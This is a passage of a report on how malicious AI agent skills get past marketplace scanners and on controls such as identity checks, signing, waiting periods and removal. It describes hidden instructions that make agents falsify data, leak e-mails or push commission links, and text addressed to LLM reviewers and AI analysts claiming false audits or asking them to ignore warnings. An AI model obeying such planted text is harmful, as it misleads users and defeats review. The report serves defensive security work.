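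## How have attackers adapted to automated reviewers?

Attackers can evade a reviewer by changing a skill after it is approved. They have also kept submitting skills that are malicious from the start, and some have gotten these past the scanners that ClawHub added after the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, often without changing much.

It isn't always clear whether a new trick is a response to scanning. ClawHavoc kept its malware on outside servers before ClawHub scanned skills automatically, and an instruction hidden on a web page may be meant to fool people rather than software. The clearest adaptations are those with no other plausible purpose, such as a message addressed to automated reviewers.

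### Five skills that scanners did not block

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that by April, ClawHub was using fixed patterns, an LLM and VirusTotal to check skills. Tencent thought these checks would stop attacks as crude as ClawHavoc.

Attackers have not always needed to change much. Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May as assistants for users of TradingView, a financial charting site. Both had the same kind of fake requirement as ClawHavoc and led to a program that steals data from Macs. The attackers used a new server and a different stealer but otherwise kept the old template. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two skills and gave no verdict on the other.

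The third skill, `omnicogg`, delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that researchers knew from the earlier campaigns. One of its files was so large that many scanners would skip it. This is the clearest case of evasion among the five, because the extra size had no other use. A marketplace should be able to stop it easily by refusing any file it can't scan in full. VirusTotal's result was clean, but detection wasn't the only problem. The security company JFrog had publicly identified the skill in March, yet nobody had acted on the report, and people could still download the skill in mid-May.

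The last two skills made money for their publishers without installing malware. `money-radar` offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The publisher could change this list at any time. Instructions in SKILL.md required the agent to always use the links that earned someone a commission. `letssendit` had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. According to Unit 42, the operator bought the token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

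A scanner that looks for password theft would be unlikely to flag either of these. The publishers may not have designed them to avoid scanners, since commissions and token schemes are profitable anyway. They are therefore better evidence of what the scanners don't cover than of deliberate evasion.

Unit 42 reported all five skills to ClawHub. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts, and on 1 June ClawHub announced that Nvidia would help screen skills. The five are a small fraction of the tens of thousands of skills on the marketplace. The scanners' miss rate can't be calculated from them, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many malicious ones the scanners blocked.

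### Skills that contain no malware

Several of these attacks left nothing for an antivirus engine to find. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 more skills, all from one account, that kept the malicious part on other websites after ClawHub added VirusTotal scans. OpenSourceMalware concludes that ClawHub can't do much about such skills.

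VirusTotal's Code Insight tool uses one of Google's Gemini models to read a whole skill and summarise what it would do. In February, VirusTotal described a supposed finance skill that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine had flagged. Code Insight identified the danger from the skill's instructions, which told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. A marketplace can therefore flag a skill for its instructions even though it may not be able to inspect the program they refer to.

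Objecting to every such instruction would also block honest publishers, because many useful skills need other software. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether each source is trustworthy, and attackers can change their sources quickly. The TradingView skills passed review with a new server, even though their method was more than three months old.

### Instructions hidden from people

In October 2026, VirusTotal published a larger analysis as the third part of its series *From Automation to Infection*. It covers 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal, which classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. That share isn't a base rate for any marketplace, because submissions to a malware-checking service probably include unusually many suspicious files. A companion post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), looks at concealment.

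Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code and did harm entirely through plain-language instructions. Most publishers did not try to hide the malicious instruction or code, so anyone who opened the files could see it, though it might look routine. VirusTotal found that the publisher had concealed the malicious instruction in only 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%).

| Kind of concealment | Skills |
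|---|---|
| Text placed out of view in the file | 56 |
| Text that web pages don't display | 28 |
| Invisible characters | 6 |

One of these skills looked up World Health Organization statistics but contained a hidden instruction to report no malaria in Nigeria, regardless of the data. Another helped people write sales e-mails and secretly sent a copy of each one, along with the user's research, to an outside address. A sandbox that monitors for data theft might catch the second skill but would probably miss the first, which only makes the agent give a false answer.

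VirusTotal counted a skill among the 90 only if the concealed part contained an instruction that its own system had flagged as malicious. A harmless hidden note in an otherwise malicious skill didn't count. VirusTotal calls the results lower bounds. They also miss any skill whose publisher hid an instruction well enough to fool VirusTotal's system, because that skill wouldn't be among the 6,637. The 1.4% is the share of detected malicious skills that hid a flagged instruction, and the share among undetected ones could be much higher.

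The 90 skills also include fewer than 90 separate attacks. Fourteen of them used a hidden comment to register the agent with an outside hub. Some of the six with invisible characters were demonstrations with harmless or unfinished instructions, including one that listed Snyk's research lab as its author.

VirusTotal couldn't count the skills that tell an agent to save instructions in its long-term memory or not to mention what it is doing. Legitimate skills use similar phrases, and simple rules couldn't reliably tell them from malicious ones. Saved instructions can keep working after the user deletes the skill, so removing it from a marketplace may not end the attack.

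In the post, VirusTotal recommends that reviewers read the raw file to its end instead of the version that a web page displays. Scanners should reveal or remove invisible characters and reduce long gaps before they analyse the text, so that the model or rule receives what the agent would. Agents should ask the user before letting a skill change their memory or configuration files. VirusTotal doesn't say which marketplaces follow these recommendations. ClawHub's known changes are broader. It added checks after ClawHavoc, then Nvidia's scanner in June.

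### Text addressed to the reviewer

A skill's publisher can include a passage meant to change an LLM reviewer's verdict. The passage might falsely claim that experts have already checked the skill, or ask the model to approve it. Such passages can influence the model because it receives the marketplace's instructions followed by the skill, both as text. They make no difference to an antivirus engine, which compares files with known patterns.

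VirusTotal found a message to automated reviewers in a skill that posed as a security tool for checking agents' memory files. The skill contained a hidden instruction to add a slogan to every answer and to remember to keep doing so. The message, in the skill's last line, was a claim that an outside auditor had found the skill safe and a request to ignore any warnings. VirusTotal still classed the skill as malicious, though other scanners may have judged it differently. The slogan was nearly harmless, and the skill may have been a prank or a demonstration.

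The evidence about effects is better for ordinary malware, which security companies also increasingly analyse with language models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples that Cisco's research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text meant to influence an AI analyst. The earliest was a script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer, with a comment telling AI tools that it was a harmless mathematical program. The comment did not change what the script did. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four attackers.

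In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. A marketplace could hardly accept a reviewer that strangers could sway that often. The figure covers only the best techniques, and Talos tested malware files, not skills, so it isn't an estimate of how often such text would work on ClawHub. An attacker who could keep resubmitting might also succeed more often than one limited to a single attempt.

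Fetterman argues that this kind of text is always detectable, because it has to be readable to affect the model. The argument is convincing for ordinary malware, since few developers have any reason to address an AI analyst in their code, but less so for skills, which consist largely of instructions to an AI. A scanner has to notice that a passage is meant for the reviewer instead of the agent, and some passages aren't clearly meant for either. The 85 brand-impersonating skills that Liu and colleagues traced to one actor all contained a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, which could reassure a customer and an LLM reviewer equally well.

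Fetterman advises building AI tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. For a skill reviewer, that means assessing what an instruction would make an agent do, rather than obeying it. It also means giving no weight to a publisher's claim that the skill has passed an audit, unless the marketplace can confirm the audit through another source.

### What the extension stores would lead one to expect

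Most of these adaptations have close parallels in browser extensions and apps. The table compares that record with what researchers have observed in skills.

| Adaptation | Extension and app stores | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Republishing near-copies | Common among removed Chrome extensions | Observed in early 2026 |
| Keeping the harmful part on a server | Observed, including in ShadyPanda's extensions | Observed before and after ClawHub added scanning |
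| Changing after approval | Observed in extensions and apps | Observed on skills.sh |
| Delaying the attack | Observed, for up to several days | A few probable cases; many triggers of unknown purpose |
| Hijacking an honest developer's account | Observed | Observed in the TrojanPony campaign |
| Buying an established product | Observed | Expected |
| Building a clean record for years | Observed in Clean Master | Expected |
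| Avoiding permissions that attract scrutiny | Suspected by Hsu and colleagues | Expected |
| Addressing text to an LLM reviewer | No case among the extension studies | Observed, with little evidence of success |

The three entries marked only as expected are predictions. Skills have existed as a public format only since late 2025, so no publisher could yet have spent five years building a good reputation. Attackers may also have little reason to wait that long or to pay for a popular skill, since the TradingView skills got onto ClawHub with a template that was already well known. If scanners start to block such simple attacks reliably, the slower and more expensive methods should become more attractive.

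Evidence from the extension stores also suggests that a skill scanner's measured accuracy will decline as attackers change their methods. This problem, called concept drift, weakened classifiers for extensions. No published study has yet followed one skill scanner long enough to measure it.

### What evasion gives away

Attempts to evade review can also help defenders. It's often impossible to tell from ordinary wording whether a publisher is careless or dishonest, but a careless publisher has no reason to write a false audit result for a scanner. Talos treats messages to AI analysts as a sign of malware and searches for them. A marketplace could similarly treat hidden text as a reason to examine a skill more closely.

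Hidden text or a message to reviewers shouldn't be grounds for automatic removal. Web pages and documents often contain hidden comments for ordinary reasons, and some languages need invisible characters to display correctly. A security skill might quote a message to reviewers as an example. VirusTotal doesn't report how many of the 29,241 skills it didn't class as malicious had these features, so nobody can calculate the false-positive rate from its data.

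Defenders can also link new attacks to old ones, because attackers often reuse skills, servers and templates. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found that publishers often copied malicious skills and uploaded them again under slightly different names. One server address kept recurring, and Unit 42 recognised it behind `omnicogg`. Unit 42 also recognised the TradingView skills from their template, even though their server was new. These links are good evidence that researchers can connect variants once they look, but not that marketplaces were doing so in time, since ClawHub had left all three skills available.

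Scripts that share a template may come from different attackers. Talos concluded that the people who copied the comment from the first script were acting independently. A marketplace can use a match to decide which skills to inspect, but it needs more evidence before banning one account for another's attack.

The evidence that attackers lose much time or money when an attempt fails is weaker. Bans have some effect when an attacker relies on one account. In February, VirusTotal tied 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub user, and the 37 skills that OpenSourceMalware found also came from one account, so a ban could have removed either group at once. But none of these sources measures how much time or money an attacker needs to start again with a new account. ClawHub also lets publishers see scan results and resubmit after a malicious verdict, which makes another attempt easier.

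Attackers didn't always have to replace their servers either. Unit 42 found that the main server from the February attacks was still receiving traffic from new skills more than three months after researchers exposed it.

Losing an account did little to contain the TrojanPony campaign, in which attackers imitated popular coding skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the attacker's original account was gone by late November, but 487 repositories still held the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of someone else's repository, and 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen login. Many of the people who made the forks may not have known what they were copying. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed all three outside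 audits.

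## What can a marketplace do besides scanning submissions?

A marketplace can also control who publishes, what a skill may do, which copy of it users receive and what happens after something goes wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these controls reduces the number of malicious skills. The best evidence comes from past attacks, which show what a given control would or wouldn't have stopped.

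### Knowing who the publisher is

Identity checks make it harder to impersonate a known company or to return after a ban. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow plugins only from people or organisations whose identity OpenAI has verified. Anthropic's plugin directory checks through GitHub whether the submitter can change the repository, which confirms that they control the files but doesn't confirm their legal name. The official MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers, requires publishers to prove through a GitHub account or a web domain that they control the name they publish under.

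skills.sh has no submission step at which to ask for proof. As Nesbitt (2026), in *Skills registry threat models*, points out, such a marketplace inherits GitHub's names, along with whatever security each publisher's GitHub account happens to have. Marketplaces that assign their own names mostly give them to whoever asks first, without checking for near-copies. That check would be cheap, and it could have caught the ClawHavoc skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own tool.

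An ownership check can fail, too. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) include a flaw that let the MCP Registry accept some packages without completing the check. Even a correct check is weak evidence of safety. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) argues that people who install a plugin are trusting the developer's entire release pipeline, and that a break-in anywhere along it reaches all of them. Clean Master had Google's "Verified" status when its publisher turned it into spyware.

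Changes in a publisher's history may be more useful than the history itself. Nesbitt finds that marketplaces mostly don't tell users when a skill gets new maintainers or when a long-dormant account releases something. Either would be a good reason to check the next version more closely.

### Disclosure and permissions

Anthropic's submission form asks whether a plugin handles personal data, how long it keeps data, and whether any of it goes to a service that the publisher hasn't declared as a connection. A publisher who intends to steal data can lie on the form, but the lie gives Anthropic grounds for removal.

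Anthropic's directory policy also bans hidden instructions, paid product placements, and skills that direct Claude to fetch its behavioural instructions from outside sources. These rules would probably have excluded `money-radar`, with its commission links, and AIR's demonstration, if a reviewer had noticed the breach. OpenClaw is less strict. It advises ClawHub's publishers to declare the permissions and settings their skills need, and lets users report those who don't.

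A declaration would protect users better if their agents enforced it. According to Nesbitt, a skill normally inherits every power the user has given the agent for that session. Skills can list the tools they are allowed to use, but some agents enforce the list, some treat it as advice and some ignore it. Some treat the listed tools as approved in advance, which lets a skill use its list to switch off the user's confirmation prompts. Most agents also let an update ask for another password without alerting the user. Chrome asks for consent when an extension's new version needs more permissions, and agents could do the same, but that is up to the companies that make them.

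A company that runs both the agent and the directory can do more. Anthropic rejects connectors, the MCP servers in its directory, if they combine reading and writing in one tool. Claude can then run a tool labelled read-only without asking, but always asks before using one labelled destructive. Publishers write these labels themselves, so the review has to catch tools falsely labelled read-only, which could otherwise run without a prompt. OpenAI checks such labels automatically. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company also refuses plugins with lifecycle hooks, which run commands automatically at certain points in a session. Developers who need hooks can still offer their plugins for manual installation.

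Users also tire of prompts. Nesbitt notes that people click through the dialog asking whether they trust a project, because it appears every time they open one.

### The reviewed copy and its signature

A marketplace can prevent the kind of switch that happened on skills.sh by distributing the same files it reviewed. The six operators differ widely on this.

| Operator | Who can publish | What users receive | Check on updates |
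|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Account holders | ClawHub's stored copy | Scan of each version |
| skills.sh | Anyone with a public repository | Files from the publisher's repository | Outside audits |
| NVIDIA's verified skills | NVIDIA's product teams | Signed files from NVIDIA's catalogue | Scan before publication |
| MCP Registry | Owners of a verified name | A description, with the software held elsewhere | Security scanning left to others |
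| Anthropic's plugin directory | People who can change the repository | The last published version | Scan of each version, sometimes a human review |
| OpenAI's plugin directory | Verified people and organisations | The approved package, plus tools on publishers' servers | Review of new packages, daily scans of tools |

The Model Context Protocol project doesn't let publishers change the registry's description of a version once it is published, but the program itself can still change if it runs on someone else's server.

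A digital signature lets a user check who signed a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. If an outsider alters SKILL.md or adds a script after the publisher of `meeting-minutes` signs it, the check will fail. But a signature doesn't protect users from a dishonest publisher. If the publisher signs a version that secretly uploads the notes, the signature will be valid, because the files haven't changed since the publisher signed them.

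NVIDIA signs a skill only after it has scanned the whole folder, dealt with the findings and completed a skill card, which records the skill's purpose, owner, dependencies and known risks. A valid signature shows that the user has the version NVIDIA reviewed, but NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The signature doesn't cover a web page that the skill reads, so AIR could have changed its outside page without invalidating a signature.

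Signing takes the publisher little effort, but somebody has to check the signature. NVIDIA tells users to install a separate program and run a command, which many won't do. An agent that checked signatures automatically would protect far more people. Signing was only a proposal on ClawHub when Koc and colleagues described the marketplace's review process in May 2026.

### Updates and waiting periods

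By default, a new version of a plugin that passes the scans goes live only when an Anthropic employee publishes it, and the previous version stays available until then. Anthropic can also let a plugin's later versions go live automatically. If an update to a listed plugin fails the security scan, later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin, which stops a publisher from quietly submitting variations until one passes. Anthropic describes its basic review of plugins as automated and reserves additional review for those with a "Verified" badge, so it is unclear how much the employee reads before publishing.

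OpenAI requires a new package for every change to a skill and reviews each package separately. For tools on publishers' servers, it instead runs a daily scan and releases changes that pass. If it holds a change, users keep the previously approved description of the tool. But a publisher may be able to change the program behind a tool without changing its description, much as researchers did with their Alexa trip planner.

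The main drawback is delay. Scans take up to two hours, according to OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors*, but human review has taken much longer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer hesitated to make small improvements because approval might take another 90 days. According to a later reply, publication should now be much faster.

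A marketplace could also delay the installation of every new version. Nesbitt reports that package managers, the tools programmers use to install shared code, have begun to adopt waiting periods of 24 to 72 hours. These are not yet common for skills, so the first person to install a malicious version is in effect testing it.

The attack on skills.sh suggests that a waiting period before new versions reach users helps if somebody examines them during the wait. Researchers reported the attacker's two PyPI packages within two hours, so a three-day wait could have protected almost everyone. Nobody noticed the altered skills for three weeks, so the same wait would only have postponed the thefts. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so reviewers would need a way to waive it.

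A marketplace can also release a new version gradually, starting with a small share of users. This works well for catching bugs, because users notice when a program crashes. They are much less likely to notice a stolen password, so the marketplace would need other ways to detect harm to the first users. None of the six operators seems to use gradual release for skills.

### Where to spend human review

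Human reviewers can't read everything that scanners flag. The expert who checked browser extensions took 15 minutes on each. At that speed, one person would need about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of work, to review the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious in May.

A marketplace could prioritize the most-installed plugins for human review, because installs are very unevenly distributed. Anthropic's list of the most popular Claude plugins showed more than a million installs for each of the top two and about 385,000 for the fifth. A person could read every update to the top fifty. Anthropic already does something similar with connectors. It automatically selects the ones it considers highly useful and gives them a slower review, in which people test each tool.

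The permissions a skill requests also matter, since a skill that can run commands and read passwords can do more damage than one that only formats text. A person's judgement is most likely to change the outcome when scanners disagree. Koc and colleagues suggest concentrating human labelling on disputed skills, though they call this a direction and not a commitment. But disagreement alone is a poor filter, because ClawHub's scanners disagree about most of the skills they flag.

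An example with invented numbers shows how the three can work together. A reviewer has 45 minutes, needs 15 for each skill and is always right. Three scanners have checked six skills. The marketplace automatically holds any skill that all three scanners flag, and will publish the rest today unless the reviewer objects. A skill has a 0.1% chance of being malicious if no scanner flags it, 1% if one does and 5% if two do. Its authority ranges from 1 (text only) to 3 (commands, passwords and network access). Its priority score is expected installs × authority × chance of being malicious.

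| Skill | Expected installs | Authority | Scanners flagging it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency tracker (new) | 2,000 | 3 | 2 | 300 |
| Writing style guide (update) | 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Coding assistant (update) | 50,000 | 3 | 0 | 150 |
| E-mail sorter (new) | 3,000 | 3 | 1 | 90 |
| Cloud deployment tool (new) | 500 | 3 | 2 | 75 |
| Recipe formatter (new) | 100 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

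The reviewer should read the first three, which account for 650 of the 820 points, or 79% of the expected harm. Reading the three skills that two scanners flagged would cover only 46%. The coding assistant is in the first three, even though no scanner flagged it, because a bad update would reach so many people, as happened with Clean Master.

The authority scores assume that agents enforce the limits a skill declares. If they don't, every skill should score 3, but the reviewer would still choose the same three skills here.

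A new skill's reach is the hardest number to estimate. Instead of relying on an estimate, a marketplace could review a skill again when it passes, say, 1,000 installs or enters the trending list. Publishers who inflate their install counts would only trigger that review sooner. The marketplace should also spend some reviewer time on randomly chosen skills that no scanner flagged, because that is the only way to learn how much the whole system misses.

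### Monitoring and user reports

The operator can keep testing a skill after listing it. OpenAI's daily scans of tools are the most regular example among the six. Anthropic's terms allow it to test listed software at any time but don't require it to. Repeated scans can catch changed files or newly recognised malware, but they don't record what a skill does on users' computers. Such a record would be better evidence than another scan, but it would also mean collecting details of people's files and work.

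ClawHub users can report a skill with a button on the skill's page. The *Contact* page on skills.sh directs users to Vercel's security disclosure process. The MCP project asks users to report a malicious server to both the registry and whoever hosts the software. The registry's operators are still considering community reporting and AI-based detection as further defences against spam.

Reports are easy to collect but take a lot of work to sort, and people can misuse them. Nesbitt warns that a badly designed limit on reports can let a few accounts hide any number of honest skills. OpenClaw may act against accounts that abuse reporting. Good reports can also go unanswered, as JFrog's warning about `omnicogg` did.

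### Removal and the copies already installed

Delisting a skill stops most new installations, but it may not affect the copies people already have. Google can disable a malicious extension in every user's browser, but none of the six operators clearly promises to do the same for skills.

- When a publisher delists a plugin from Anthropic's directory, installed copies stop receiving updates and "may be removed". Anthropic doesn't say when it would remove them.
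- OpenClaw can hide a listing or revoke a release. According to a copy of its staff instructions on Tessl, another skill marketplace, moderators can permanently withdraw one exact version and direct new users to a safe one. OpenClaw's public rules on moderation don't provide for disabling installed copies.
- The MCP Registry marks a removed server as "deleted" but usually leaves its description available. Other catalogues that copy the registry then decide for themselves whether to drop the server.
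- On skills.sh, a flagged skill disappears from search results, but people who have installed it must delete it themselves.

None of the six seems to have publicly committed to notifying everyone who installed a malicious skill. Other plugin stores have had this gap too. In *Notify when installed plugins have been removed from the community repo*, an older thread on the forum for the note-taking app Obsidian, a user describes learning only by chance that a plugin had been removed.

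A marketplace could notify users directly if it kept a record of who had downloaded what. Without that record, it could publish a list of withdrawn versions, which each agent would download and compare with the skills it has installed. The agent could then disable any match and tell the user which passwords to change. This would work for indexes as well as hosts, but only if the agents' makers built in the check.

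Removal also needs to be precise. Nesbitt found that several marketplaces treat withdrawing a version, removing a skill and banning its publisher as a single action. One false alarm, or one release from a stolen account, can then take down all of an honest developer's work.

Appeals limit this damage. Anthropic allows one appeal per decision, and a publisher who edits or resubmits a rejected plugin before appealing loses the right to appeal. OpenAI takes appeals by e-mail, or through its website if they concern a tool. ClawHub has a form for banned accounts and lifts holds when it confirms a false positive. The MCP Registry handles appeals in public on GitHub. None of these operators seems to publish how many appeals succeed, which would help show how often they wrongly accuse people.

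Appeals are little use to developers who don't know their listing was removed. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *App removed during re-review with no notification*, a developer reported losing a listing during a second review and then being unable to create a new app. Others described the same problem. These are only the developers' accounts, and a technical fault may have caused some of these problems.

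### Open listing or a small curated catalogue

The advantages of an open marketplace are that almost anyone can contribute and that a scanner's mistakes do less harm. If a false alarm leads to a warning instead of a refusal, the publisher loses some users but can still reach the rest. The MCP Registry is the most open. It removes malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

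But warnings are only useful if people can interpret them. In March, Socket's *vercel* (2026), a security audit on skills.sh, gave a skill for managing websites a "Fail" even though it described the skill as benign and proportionate to its purpose. In April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *vercel* (2026) passed the same skill. The skill may have changed in between, but a user who saw both results would have little idea what to do. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *vercel-deploy* (2026) failed a different skill as high risk, largely because it told users to store a password-like key where other programs could read it. That is a fair criticism of careless design, but a skill built to steal passwords might get the same "Fail" label.

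A marketplace with a small catalogue can check each skill more thoroughly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a scanner would wrongly flag about two of 200 honest skills, and a person could clear both in half an hour. Among 67,000 honest skills, it would flag about 670. NVIDIA publishes verified skills only from its own product teams, so it doesn't have to verify the identity of outside publishers. It also has an agent attempt the same tasks with and without each skill and publishes the difference in results, so its checks cover whether a skill is useful as well as whether it looks safe.

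Curation mainly hurts honest developers whose work is never accepted. Anthropic decides what to include in Claude Code's official marketplace, for example, and a developer without a reputation may have no way to earn one there. Users also have to trust the curator's work. Nesbitt observes that a "curated marketplace" is often just a list of repositories whose names and descriptions somebody has looked at, without anyone reading the files. Anthropic warns in its own guide to plugins that it can't verify that they work as intended.

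Several operators combine the two models. Claude Code has an official marketplace and an open community marketplace with automated screening. Anthropic's connectors start with a "Community" label, and some later become "Verified". Their tools run the same way under either label, but only verified connectors can display embedded websites.

Marketplaces and agent makers could extend that last rule to more dangerous powers. An unknown developer's skill could be listed at once but have no access to passwords or the network until a person had reviewed it. A wrongly flagged publisher would then lose some features for a while instead of the whole listing. The rule would depend on agents enforcing permissions for each skill, which many don't yet do.
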